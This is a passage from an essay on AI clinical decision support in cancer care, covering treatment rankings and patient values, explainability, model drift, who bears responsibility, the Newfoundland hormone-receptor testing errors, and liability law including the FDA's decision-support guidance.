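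*Artificial Intelligence in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* proposes a similar design for one type of blood cancer, in which the software estimates the benefits and harms of each treatment before anyone applies the patient's preferences. Nobody has yet trained the complete model. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* recommends that doctors presenting such estimates compare the same outcomes for every option and give them as absolute frequencies over a set period, such as 60 out of 100 patients alive after two years. The software should not guess a patient's values from demographic data.

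Leaving out the ranking has drawbacks. Clinicians may want one, and *Need Analysis of Clinician-Oriented Integrated Precision Oncology Decision Support Tools* lists a personalised ranking of treatments among the functions that could support them. Five regimens with four outcomes each would give a patient 20 numbers, and many patients would reasonably ask the doctor what she recommends. The doctor would then have to rank the options herself. Her priorities may be no more visible than the software's, although the patient can question her about them. Someone also has to find out what the patient wants, which *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* treats as a task that needs its own methods.

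Even a list of outcomes involves some value judgements. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* points out that predictive models and decision aids affect which information people see and how uncertain it appears. If a table has no column for fatigue, for example, patients may give fatigue less weight than they otherwise would.

Separating predicted outcomes from value judgments is hardest for a series of doses. The outcome of today's dose depends on later doses, which a reinforcement learner selects using its reward weights. Its forecast for today's dose therefore assumes some set of values. Designers could train several complete policies with different weights and show patients the predicted outcomes of each, but they would have to repeat this if a patient's wishes changed during treatment.

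Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, still rank treatments but take the weights from the patient. A questionnaire at each stage of treatment estimates how much she values efficacy compared with low toxicity, so the weights can change with her preferences. The two weights add up to 1, and regimen A would rank first for patients who put more than about 76% of the weight on survival, which is the same threshold as $w$ = 0.32.

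This is close to what McDougall asked for, but Zhong and Wang have tested it only in simulations. Their score also assumes that a patient will trade survival against toxicity at a constant rate. A pianist who would refuse any treatment likely to damage the nerves in her hands doesn't fit that assumption.

Current systems differ in how much they recommend. ArteraAI's prostate software does not rank treatments, while Qin and colleagues' program and CURATE.AI each recommend one option. OncoBrain drafts a plan, but the one real patient it was used for could still choose among several drugs using figures for each.

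Molecular tests also involve value judgements. The cautious score boundaries in TAILORx, for example, meant accepting that more women might have unnecessary chemotherapy. But an oncologist can see both the score and the boundary, and explain to a patient any reasons for disregarding the boundary.

### Reasons for an individual patient

A defender can respond to the demand for an explanation by citing London's point that doctors already rely on treatments whose mechanism they don't know. Besides lithium, his 2019 essay mentions aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked.

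London adds that plausible explanations have harmed cancer patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually disproved this theory. Another mistaken theory led oncologists to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant.

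London concludes that tested performance matters more than explanation. If a black box is more accurate than a simpler model, refusing to use it can lead to deaths. He points out that a doctor's judgement can also be opaque, since the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that led to her decision. He wants regulators to limit each program to the tasks for which researchers have shown it to be accurate, and he wants trials that compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients.

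This strongly supports Eckardt and colleagues, because it holds software to the standard that oncologists already apply to drugs. However, a trial shows how well a program works for a group, and the oncologist may need to know whether her patient is an exception. London himself discusses a program that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who withheld intensive care because of the low predicted risk would have put them in danger.

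London argues that doctors should use a program only for the question it has been shown to answer. That is good advice, but it is easier to follow if the doctor can see that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The tumour board that almost decided against operating on a bleeding woman faced a similar problem.

The patient may want reasons too. Even with a successful trial of the program, the oncologist could explain only why she consulted it, not why it recommends chemotherapy for this patient. Part of the missing explanation is a value judgment about how much the program's score counts survival against toxicity. Developers can disclose that weighting even if the neural network that predicts survival is a black box.

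*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* gives a more practical response to the argument from accuracy. Clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and patients gain nothing from software their doctors won't use. The sepsis experiment described earlier is some evidence against this, because explanations did not make clinicians more likely to follow the advice.

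*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical software that doesn't explain its output. That conclusion seems right for decision support as long as the doctor can check the advice in other ways. At a minimum, she needs to know which patients researchers tested the program on and which facts about her own patient it did not receive.

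### New patients and new versions

A laboratory follows a fixed procedure for an assay and regularly checks its results. Developers can also keep a model unchanged, but the patients, treatments and equipment around it are outside their control. Qi, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* that a model that does well on its developers' data may do worse in other hospitals, in other populations or with other scanners.

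Their review includes an ovarian cancer model, published in 2021 by He and colleagues, that predicts survival from the activity of 14 immune genes. The team developed it with data from 420 patients and tested it on 370 others. For five-year survival, its concordance fell from 0.765 in the first group to 0.679 in the second. Concordance is roughly the share of pairs of patients for whom a model correctly predicts who will die first, and guessing would score 0.5.

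The performance figure for one-year survival rose from 0.760 to 0.860, so performance does not always fall in new patients. The test used existing data, so it does not show that the model got worse after doctors started using it. Because the model is a score based on gene activity, the example does not support a simple contrast between stable molecular tests and unstable software. Oncotype DX deserves more trust because of its validation rather than because it is a molecular test.

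A treatment recommendation usually goes out of date faster than a test result. A sample that had an EGFR mutation when a laboratory tested it in 2020 still has that mutation, but recommendations learned from patients treated in 2020 don't reflect a drug that became available in 2025. Updating the program can solve this problem, but the updated version is not the one researchers tested.

A defender can answer that hospitals should use version control. The developer numbers each release and leaves it unchanged, and the patient's record shows which release produced the advice. Before installing a new release, the hospital runs it on past cases with known outcomes and examines those where the advice has changed. If the new release does worse, the hospital keeps the old one. Laboratories can make a similar check by comparing a new batch of chemicals with the previous one. For a language model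 that runs on a company's own servers, this works only if the company keeps the old version available.

A program can become less accurate without being changed, because the patients are different, and version control does not detect this. The hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes, which is difficult with small numbers. Suppose a program gives each of 40 patients a 20% risk of metastasis, so about eight should develop it. If the forecasts are right, there is only about a 4% chance of 13 or more cases, so 13 is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. But if the true risk has risen to 30%, the hospital should expect about 12 cases, and it will miss the change more often than not. Hospitals would therefore have to pool their results, and might still wait years for the metastases to appear.

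### From a measurement to a chosen dose

The software in this field reports very different things, and the comparison with molecular data fits some of them much better than others:

| What the software reports | Example | What the oncologist still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement | The number of cells that carry a certain protein | What the number means for the patient |
| A risk score | ArteraAI's ten-year risk of metastasis | Whether a treatment would reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile |
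| The predicted benefit of a treatment | Artera's test for hormone therapy | Whether the benefit outweighs the side effects for this patient |
| A ranking of treatments | Qin and colleagues' ovarian cancer program | Whether the ranking reflects the patient's priorities and all the relevant facts |
| A single dose | CURATE.AI | Whether to accept it, often without seeing the alternatives |

Whether a program's output is closer to a test result or a treatment recommendation depends on what the program reports, not on how complicated it is. A neural network that counts cells produces something close to an ordinary measurement, which a pathologist can check by recounting. CURATE.AI's curve is simple enough for a doctor to inspect, but the program recommends a dose.

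The comparison works well for measurements, and it works for risk scores validated in the relevant patients. It can extend to the predicted benefit of a treatment, but that requires stronger evidence. Qi and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Hendifar and colleagues used biopsy images to predict which of two types of chemotherapy would work better for patients with advanced pancreatic cancer. In 299 new patients, the prediction was linked to how well each type worked. But the treatments were not assigned at random, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. Artera's hormone therapy test has better support because its developers checked it against a randomised trial.

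A treatment ranking differs from a test result because it combines predicted outcomes with a judgement about how much each outcome matters. A trial can show that a ranking helps patients on average, but not that this judgement is right for a particular patient. A ranking is more like a guideline or a colleague's opinion. Oncologists properly rely on those too, but they can read the reasons for a guideline and ask a colleague to defend an opinion. A single recommended dose is even less like a test result if the oncologist sees neither the alternatives nor the reasons for rejecting them.

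Health workers in South Africa have received both a test result and a treatment recommendation based on the same patient sample. *Potentials and challenges of next generation sequencing-guided individualized treatment* (Tu, Barrenechea-Pulache and colleagues, 2026) reports on a focus group with 11 of them, mostly doctors and nurses, who treated drug-resistant tuberculosis. A laboratory sequenced the bacteria's genome to find out which drugs the bacteria resisted, and a program used the result to recommend a combination of drugs.

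The participants felt that they kept their autonomy and full responsibility. But they were uncomfortable when the program departed from their guidelines, for example when it recommended two drugs they did not normally combine. They also did not fully trust the sequencing, because its results sometimes disagreed with those of an older test. One participant did not know many of the resistance patterns and felt obliged to trust the report.

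Tu and colleagues then changed the program to depart from the standard treatment only when sequencing finds resistance to one of the standard drugs. One focus group on an infectious disease is weak evidence about oncologists, but cancer software could follow the same rule. It would recommend the guideline treatment by default and suggest something else only when a test result gives a reason that the oncologist can check.

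## What "final responsibility" means and whether the oncologist can bear it alone

Eckardt and colleagues write that final responsibility "undoubtedly lies with the oncologist", but give no argument and cite no source. A person can be responsible for something in one sense and not in another. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. The captain said exceptional storms were responsible for the loss, meaning they had caused it. A civil court nevertheless held him legally responsible for the loss of life and property.

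### Five senses of responsibility

Suppose a program recommends a full dose of chemotherapy for a woman with failing kidneys. The oncologist prescribes it, the drug builds up in the woman's body, and she dies of an infection. When her family asks who is responsible, they could mean five different things.

Asking who is responsible for the patient's death could mean asking who caused it. The prescription was the last of several causes, which also included the program's recommendation, the developers' choice of training data and the hospital's decision to install the program. A person can also cause a death without doing wrong, as when a surgeon operates faultlessly but still causes a fatal bleed.

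They could be asking who had the authority to decide. That was the oncologist, provided the woman consented, and everyone knew it before anything went wrong. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) cites official guidance from the National Health Service in England that a healthcare professional must take the final decision when AI supports it.

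The oncologist is also the obvious person to give the family the explanation they are owed, because she knew the patient and chose the treatment. Eckardt and colleagues hold that patients have an "inherent right to be well-informed" about the background to a treatment decision. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* notes that patients expect physicians to explain how medical AI works and to address worries about its safety, which may be impossible with a black box. If so, the oncologist can tell the family why she consulted the program, but not why it recommended a full dose.

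Blame is a judgement about how someone acted. Whether the oncologist deserves it depends on what she knew, what she should have checked and what else she could have done. The same questions apply to the developers and the hospital's managers.

Finally, the family may want compensation. Liability, the legal duty to pay it, does not always fall on the person to blame. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong.

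Eckardt and colleagues' statement is plausible if it means that the oncologist has the authority to decide on treatment and must explain her decision, since both are part of her job. But making the final decision does not show that she alone caused any harm, deserves the blame or owes compensation. Those questions depend on the facts of the case and on the law.

"Final responsibility" may mean only authority here, because it refers to responsibility for a "taken decision". But in that sense, giving the oncologist final responsibility does little to answer the autonomy objection, because people who fear that oncologists will decide in name only already accept that oncologists will sign the orders.

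### Blame without control or knowledge

The argument against blaming the oncologist alone starts from a condition that goes back to Aristotle:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could reasonably have foreseen it.
2. An oncologist may have no control over a fault in an opaque model and no way of detecting it.
3. If such a fault leads her to harm a patient, she does not deserve the blame.
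4. The blame therefore belongs to someone else, or to nobody if no one else could control or foresee the fault either.

The second premise holds even though the oncologist can always reject the advice. She controls whether the patient receives the dose but not whether the advice is right, and her power to reject bad advice is of little use if she cannot tell it from good advice. In the CURATE.AI trial, for example, the recommended doses were already lower than usual on average, so a dose that a software fault had made too low would have looked much like the others.

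In other cases she could easily have noticed the fault. If the woman's latest blood test showed that her kidneys were failing, and the program had used last month's result, the oncologist only had to look at the chart. The argument therefore protects her from blame only for faults that a careful oncologist would have missed.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea that nobody may deserve the blame. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias thought this fair only if those people can predict and control the machine. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its behaviour depends on experiences its makers could not foresee. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the harm they do.

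His argument would apply most clearly to a reinforcement-learning program that kept adjusting its policy while treating patients. Researchers in oncology avoid this by training their programs on simulations or past records. If developers then leave the program unchanged, they can test it before release. They can't predict each error, but they can predict kinds of error, such as worse performance in patients of a type that is rare in the training data. People would blame a car manufacturer for skipping brake tests, even though it couldn't have known which cars' brakes would fail.

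That leaves a smaller gap for harms that occur even though the developer tested the program well, the hospital monitored it and the oncologist used it carefully. Medicine already has harms like this. If a patient dies from a previously unknown drug reaction, nobody is to blame, but someone still owes the family an explanation, and a country can choose to compensate them.

A family may find this harder to accept when software is involved. People see a drug reaction as bad luck but a wrong dose as someone's mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame tends to settle on the person closest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's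 reputation.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots responded wrongly. They had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, because the autopilot normally did it. An oncologist who had lost the skill of planning treatment from lack of practice would be in a similar position, although nobody has yet shown that oncologists lose the skill this way.

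Lawton and colleagues apply Elish's idea to legal liability. They warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who absorb the legal blame for a system's failures, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine, while having little control over the system. Their concern is software that presents a finished recommendation, which the clinician can only accept or replace with her own decision. She has no part in producing the advice but has to supervise it, spot its faults and resist automation bias. In their example, a program advises doctors when to start insulin. A doctor may not know that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may make her doubt her own assessment.

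They compare this with driver assistance in cars, where the human driver must take over when the system disengages. In many collisions involving Tesla's Autopilot, the system switched off less than a second before the first impact. An oncologist is better placed than that driver because she usually has hours or days to consider a treatment. But the extra time helps only if she can use it to get the missing information, and she may be unable to find out how the program performs in patients like hers.

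According to Lawton and colleagues, developers can bring software to market more cheaply and quickly if they present it as support for clinicians rather than as a diagnostic tool. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to leave the last decision to the doctor, whether or not she is well placed to make it. This is a good reason not to treat a doctor's signature as proof that someone checked the software's advice.

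Blame can also harm the clinician. Doctors involved in a serious error sometimes develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Learning how to prevent the same error helps them, but Lawton and colleagues expect this to be harder if no one can discover how the program went wrong. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests. He and his colleagues are warning of a risk, and their article does not report any case in which a court held a clinician liable for an AI system's mistake.

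### Careless reliance and shared blame

Using software does not by itself free an oncologist from blame, because she chose to rely on it and may have done so carelessly. One doctor interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study in psychiatry, imagined a colleague who sits back and trusts a program before a patient's suicide, and concluded, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Other doctors in the study disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation.

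An oncologist relies on a program carefully if she checks that it suits her patient, checks that it has the important facts, and questions any dose that is far from the usual one. If she did these things and a hidden fault in the program still led her to harm the patient, she made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. If she ignored the blood test in the example, she deserves blame even though the program was also wrong.

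The myeloma experiment described earlier is a harder case. Most physicians who had switched treatments for the frail patient kept their new choice after reading that the model had not learned from patients like him. With a real patient, they would deserve some blame for disregarding that warning. But a developer or hospital that knows about automation bias can foresee that doctors will do this. If it displays the prediction prominently and puts the warning where few doctors will take it seriously, it contributes to the error. A hospital also contributes to errors if it gives a tumour board too little time to check a treatment plan.

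Developers remain answerable for faults they could have foreseen and limitations they failed to disclose. Hospitals are answerable for choosing a suitable program, training the staff who use it and checking that it still works. Neither can pass these duties to the oncologist by asking her to click "accept", because she cannot carry them out at a patient's bedside.

Sharing responsibility doesn't weaken it, though a defender of sole responsibility might say it does. Blame isn't divided the way a debt is. If a family is owed $100,000 and the hospital pays $60,000, the other liable parties owe only $40,000. But if a pharmacist puts the wrong drug in a bag and a nurse gives it without reading the label, the pharmacist's carelessness doesn't make the nurse any less careless. Both could have prevented the harm by doing their jobs properly, and both deserve blame for not doing so.

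A more practical danger is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be hard to find anyone who answers for it. The oncologist may assume that the hospital has checked the program, while the hospital assumes that the regulator has. Making the oncologist answer for everything would at least make it clear whom to ask, and would give her a strong reason to be careful. However, care will not reveal a fault that she has no means of detecting. A better remedy is to decide in advance who makes each check, and to hold that person or organisation to it.

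Blaming only the doctor also gives the developer less reason to improve the program. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that it matters who is liable even if the patient is compensated. A clinician's employer usually pays, but a lawsuit can still harm her professionally and personally. The article also argues that a company that never has to answer for wrong advice has no incentive to make its software work better than sales require. It adds that professional regulators can remove bad doctors but that developers face no comparable mechanism. This is slightly overstated, since regulators such as the FDA assess some medical software before it goes on sale, but they assess the product, and nobody needs a licence to develop it.

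### The hormone-receptor tests in Newfoundland

If Eckardt and colleagues' comparison with molecular data is a good one, it should also apply when the data are wrong. Between 1997 and 2005, a laboratory in St John's, Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, gave wrong results for hundreds of patients with breast cancer when testing their tumours for receptors for the hormones oestrogen and progesterone. Patients whose tumours have these receptors can benefit from drugs such as tamoxifen, so a false negative could deprive a woman of effective treatment.

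According to the Canadian broadcaster CTV News, the errors came to light in the spring of 2005, when doctors questioned the test result of a patient with invasive lobular carcinoma, a breast cancer that usually has hormone receptors. A second test contradicted the first. Eastern Health, the public authority that ran the laboratory, stopped the testing there and sent stored samples to Mount Sinai Hospital in Toronto. In 317 of 763 retests for living patients, the original negative result was wrong. The retests covered only negative results, so this is not the error rate for all the laboratory's tests. The authority later said at least 425 patients were affected.

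One of them, Louise Sellars, had surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy, and was then told that she did not need further medication because her tumour lacked the receptors. The tumour did have them, and she missed three years of treatment. Her doctors had the authority to prescribe the drug but decided not to, based on the report. If the person who decides last bears all the responsibility, her doctors should have been the ones to answer for the error.

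The provincial government appointed Justice Margaret Cameron to lead a public inquiry, which reported in 2009. CTV News reported her conclusion that "the whole of the health system, to varying degrees" had failed the patients. Former employees testified that the laboratory's staff were poorly trained and supervised and had mishandled samples. The Maclean's article *Review finds Newfoundland’s largest medical lab lacking* quotes the inquiry's description of quality controls as "practically non-existent". Cameron also held management responsible, since the laboratory's failings alone could not have allowed such errors to continue for eight years. Eastern Health was slow to tell patients even after it knew of the errors, and one woman learned only in 2008 that her test had been affected. The inquiry also heard that the provincial government had largely failed to act on warnings about the laboratory.

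None of the findings that CTV News reported blamed oncologists for believing the results, though Cameron did recommend more training for clinicians. Her conclusions were about how the system had failed, as the inquiry could not make findings on civil or criminal responsibility. Patients sought compensation separately through a class action. In October 2009, Eastern Health and the patients' lawyers announced a $17.5 million settlement, subject to court approval, that would pay 349 people between $1,000 and $75,000 each.

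By July 2009, 127 of the affected patients had died, and it may never be possible to say how many would have lived with the right treatment. The health authority agreed to pay a settlement for the laboratory's errors even though, in most cases, nobody could prove that an error had caused a death.

The laboratory was in a much better position than any oncologist to notice the problem. Suppose 80% of breast tumours have the receptors, and a laboratory misses a quarter of these. It will report about 40 negative results for every 100 tumours, when there should be 20. An oncologist with ten new patients will see about four negatives instead of two. She has little reason to be suspicious, since even a perfect test would produce four or more 12% of the time. A laboratory that tests 300 tumours will report about 120 negatives instead of 60, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. A software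 developer with results from many hospitals would have the same advantage over an oncologist using the program.

However, doctors discovered the problem, because one patient's result did not fit her type of cancer. Soon afterwards, according to Maclean's, doctors also suspected that Eastern Health's laboratories were underestimating the blood levels of a drug used after organ transplants, and an external review confirmed it. Doctors therefore have a useful but limited role in catching errors. The College of American Pathologists' guideline on hormone-receptor testing divides the work in a similar way. Laboratories must run continuous quality control and submit to outside checks, while clinicians should recognise highly unusual results and try to resolve them with the pathologist.

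The case also shows the danger of dividing responsibility among many people. One patient, Myrtle Lewis, said after the inquiry that hearing those involved "putting the blame on one another" had made her lose faith in the health system. Jagdish Butany of the Canadian Association of Pathologists thought the errors could have happened anywhere in Canada because there had been no standards for this test. Cameron's first recommendation addressed both problems. According to a progress report by the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, she said that Eastern Health must identify who is responsible for keeping up with research and expert statements on this kind of testing.

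If a laboratory is responsible for its wrong results, then using software "in the same way" as molecular data implies that developers and hospitals are responsible for wrong outputs. The more closely software resembles a laboratory test, the less reasonable it is to hold the oncologist solely responsible for its errors. Eckardt and colleagues' comparison therefore counts against their claim about final responsibility, unless they meant only that the oncologist makes the final decision.

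The laboratory's staff worked badly, whereas a well-made model can be wrong about a patient even when everyone did their job. One authority ran both the laboratory and the hospitals, but software usually comes from an outside company, so a patient may have to find out which organisation was at fault.

The oncologist also has more to judge in a treatment recommendation than in a receptor result, because she cannot see the receptors but can ask whether a recommended plan suits the patient. She should therefore take more responsibility for accepting a ranking of treatments than for believing a measurement, provided she knows what the ranking is based on. Lawton and colleagues similarly think clinicians should be more willing to accept liability for decisions they understand and control, which is one reason they favour software that predicts outcomes without recommending a treatment. With such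 software, the clinician would still answer for her decision, and it would still be unclear who is liable for a defective prediction.

### Whom oncologists hold responsible

If final responsibility clearly lay with oncologists, they would probably agree that it did. *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hantel, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of a random sample of oncologists in the United States, conducted by post between November 2022 and July 2023. Of the 387 questionnaires delivered, 204 were completed, a response rate of 52.7%. The respondents worked in 37 states. About 62% were medical oncologists, who treat cancer with drugs, and the rest specialised in radiotherapy or surgery. Just over half had no training in AI.

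Hantel and colleagues asked who should be responsible for medico-legal problems caused by AI, and respondents could name more than one party:

| Party | Share of respondents who held it responsible |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 90.7% |
| Physicians | 47.1% |
| Hospitals | 43.1% |

More than half of the oncologists therefore did not include physicians among those responsible. This result counts against the word "undoubtedly", but it is weak evidence about who is responsible, because oncologists have an interest in someone else being held liable. The question also concerned legal problems, so a respondent could have held developers liable and still thought that a careless doctor deserves moral blame. Hantel and colleagues say that few respondents accepted responsibility for these problems, but nearly half did.

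The oncologists accepted more responsibility when asked about protecting patients. Most (76.5%) agreed that oncologists should protect patients from biased AI, but only 27.9% were confident that they could tell how representative a model's training data were. Many therefore accepted a duty they did not feel able to fulfil. Training might help some of them, and 93.1% said they would benefit from it. But even a well-trained oncologist cannot assess data that the developer keeps private.

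Most respondents (84.8%) also said that oncologists must be able to explain a model that helps with clinical decisions before doctors use it in the clinic. Only 23.0% said the same of patients. This fits the view that the doctor owes the patient an explanation, although applying the requirement strictly would rule out black-box models.

Hantel and colleagues then described a case in which an FDA-approved model's recommendation differed from the treatment the oncologist had planned to recommend. The most common response (36.8%) was to present both options and let the patient decide. Respondents at academic hospitals and clinics were more likely than the others to follow the model instead of their own first choice, with odds about three times as high, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.5). The patient was hypothetical and the survey predates many current language-model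 systems, so oncologists who have used such software might answer differently.

Among surveyed oncologists who did not think patients needed to be able to explain the model, about a third would still ask the patient to choose between conflicting recommendations, which Hantel and colleagues find paradoxical. This can be a good way to respect a patient's wishes if the treatments differ in ways she can weigh, such as more nausea in exchange for a lower risk of recurrence. But if the recommendations differ because one rests on a wrong estimate of how well a drug will work, the patient is least able to find the mistake. She can consent to a treatment and its known risks without taking on responsibility for an error in the advice.

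## How the law treats the doctor and the developer

A patient who is harmed after software-assisted treatment can usually bring two kinds of claim. The first is negligence, for which the patient must show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and harmed them as a result. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. Doctors always owe their patients a duty of care, so most cases depend on whether the doctor fell below the standard and whether that caused the harm.

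The second is for product liability. The patient must show that a product was defective, which roughly means less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. Often the patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, which helps when a developer tested a model properly but it was still dangerous for some patients. However, a prediction that turns out wrong does not prove a defect, since some patients will relapse even if the program was right that their risk was low.

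### One patient, four outcomes

Suppose a man has had surgery for colon cancer and the guideline recommends a full dose of chemotherapy. A program recommends 25% less because it predicts that he will tolerate the drug badly. The program is right if the lower dose gives him better prospects than the full dose.

| What the oncologist does | Likely harm | Who could face a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the software, which is right | None from the choice of dose | Nobody |
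| Follows the software, which is wrong | The cancer returns after too low a dose | The oncologist, the hospital and perhaps the developer |
| Overrides the software, which is right | The full dose causes a severe infection | The oncologist and the hospital |
| Overrides the software, which is wrong | None from the choice of dose | Nobody |

The oncologist is in a stronger position in the third case than in the second, because the guideline supports the full dose. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked through similar combinations for American doctors in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that the safest course is to give the standard treatment whatever the software recommends. If the program had recommended the full dose and the man had then developed the infection, she would have faced little risk of liability for following the recommendation.

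The law therefore gives doctors a reason to use software mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. Patients then lose the benefit of the software in the cases where it could improve on the guideline. Price and colleagues expected this to change if the profession came to see following such software as part of good care.

Even a careless oncologist may not have to pay damages, because the patient must usually prove that proper treatment would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the cancer returns in 30 of 100 such men on the full dose and in 45 of 100 on the reduced dose. Thirty of the 45 would have relapsed anyway, so the chance that the reduced dose caused a particular man's relapse is one in three, and his claim fails. If 15 of 100 men get a severe infection on the full dose and five on the reduced dose, the chance that the full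 dose caused a particular infection is two in three, and that claim can succeed.

On this test, the wrong treatment must more than double the patient's risk. The House of Lords applied it to a cancer patient in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor had negligently failed to refer Malcolm Gregg to a specialist about a lump that turned out to be lymphoma, and the delay cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. He lost by three votes to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Many American states would compensate a patient for the lost chance. Where the law doesn't, software that slightly undertreats thousands of patients could do a great deal of harm that no individual patient could prove.

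### United States

In American malpractice trials, expert witnesses tell the jury what a competent doctor would have done. An expert can point to a guideline on drug doses, but there is no comparable agreement on how thoroughly an oncologist should check a plan drafted by software.

If the patient sues, the learned intermediary rule may protect the developer. Under this rule, the manufacturer of a prescription drug or device generally fulfils its duty to warn by warning the physician, who decides what to tell the patient. If courts applied the rule to decision support, a developer could defend itself by showing that it had told oncologists which patients were missing from the training data. But few physicians in the myeloma experiment changed their choice for the frail patient after reading such a warning, so a court might ask whether a developer that knew this had warned oncologists adequately.

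The learned intermediary rule does not protect a manufacturer that fails to warn doctors properly about its product's risks. In *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada held the company liable because it had not properly warned surgeons that its breast implants could rupture inside the body. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI proceed, but that was an early ruling about a consumer app.

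The FDA does not decide who pays for harm, but its rules affect how much an oncologist can find out about a program. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The agency explains how it interprets that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), guidance dated 29 January. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four conditions:

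1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results, diagnoses and guidelines.
3. It supports a clinician's decision or makes recommendations, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on it.

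A developer can still sell software that fails the fourth condition because clinicians cannot review it, but must then comply with the rules for medical devices. ArteraAI's prostate software is a device because it analyses images. In effect, Congress lets developers avoid the FDA's scrutiny if clinicians can check the software themselves.

Small differences in the input can determine whether cancer software counts as a medical device. A program that lists the drugs approved for an EGFR test result is not a device if the test is authorised, an oncologist enters the result, and she can review the basis for the list. A program that reads a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine and recommends approved drugs is a device, because the FDA treats genetic sequences as patterns. Software that plans radiotherapy from a patient's scans is also a device, even if a clinician reviews the plan.

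One example in the guidance is software that ranks chemotherapy drugs by the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The software can be exempt from regulation if it shows the oncologist which facts about the patient it used, how its developers selected the studies and how strong each study was. It must also give her the full reports, explain the basis of the ranking and identify the studies that best match her patient. A similar program for depression fails the fourth condition because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies. These requirements would partly answer McDougall's objection that the values behind rankings are hidden, since the oncologist could see that a program ranked drugs by survival.

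The FDA does not explicitly exclude black boxes. It asks for a plain-language description of how the developers built and tested the software, however complex it is, and enough detail about the data for a clinician to judge whether they represent her patients. But it also wants her to understand how the software reached its output for the patient she is treating. In another example, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails partly because the clinician cannot find out which variables most influenced the recommendation. A deep neural network would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

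The FDA also takes automation bias into account. It regulates software for urgent decisions as a device because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice. Most cancer treatment decisions can wait a few days, so this rule rarely affects oncology software. But the FDA considers how urgent the decision is, not how busy the clinic is. A tumour board with two minutes per patient may have no more time to read the supporting studies than a doctor in an emergency.

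The 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version, which had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A program that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list still fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. A developer of software like OncoBrain seems unlikely to know in advance that every patient will have only one appropriate option.

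The guidance does not bind courts or settle a negligence claim, but it could serve as evidence. An oncologist who had the studies and the patient's data on her screen would find it hard to argue that she could not have noticed an obvious mismatch. If the developer had withheld that information, she would have a better defence, and the patient would have a stronger claim against the developer.

### England and Wales

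English courts apply the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the opinion of those doctors must withstand logical analysis. An oncologist who followed the advice to reduce the dose could therefore defend herself by calling specialists to testify that they would have done the same and to give good reasons.

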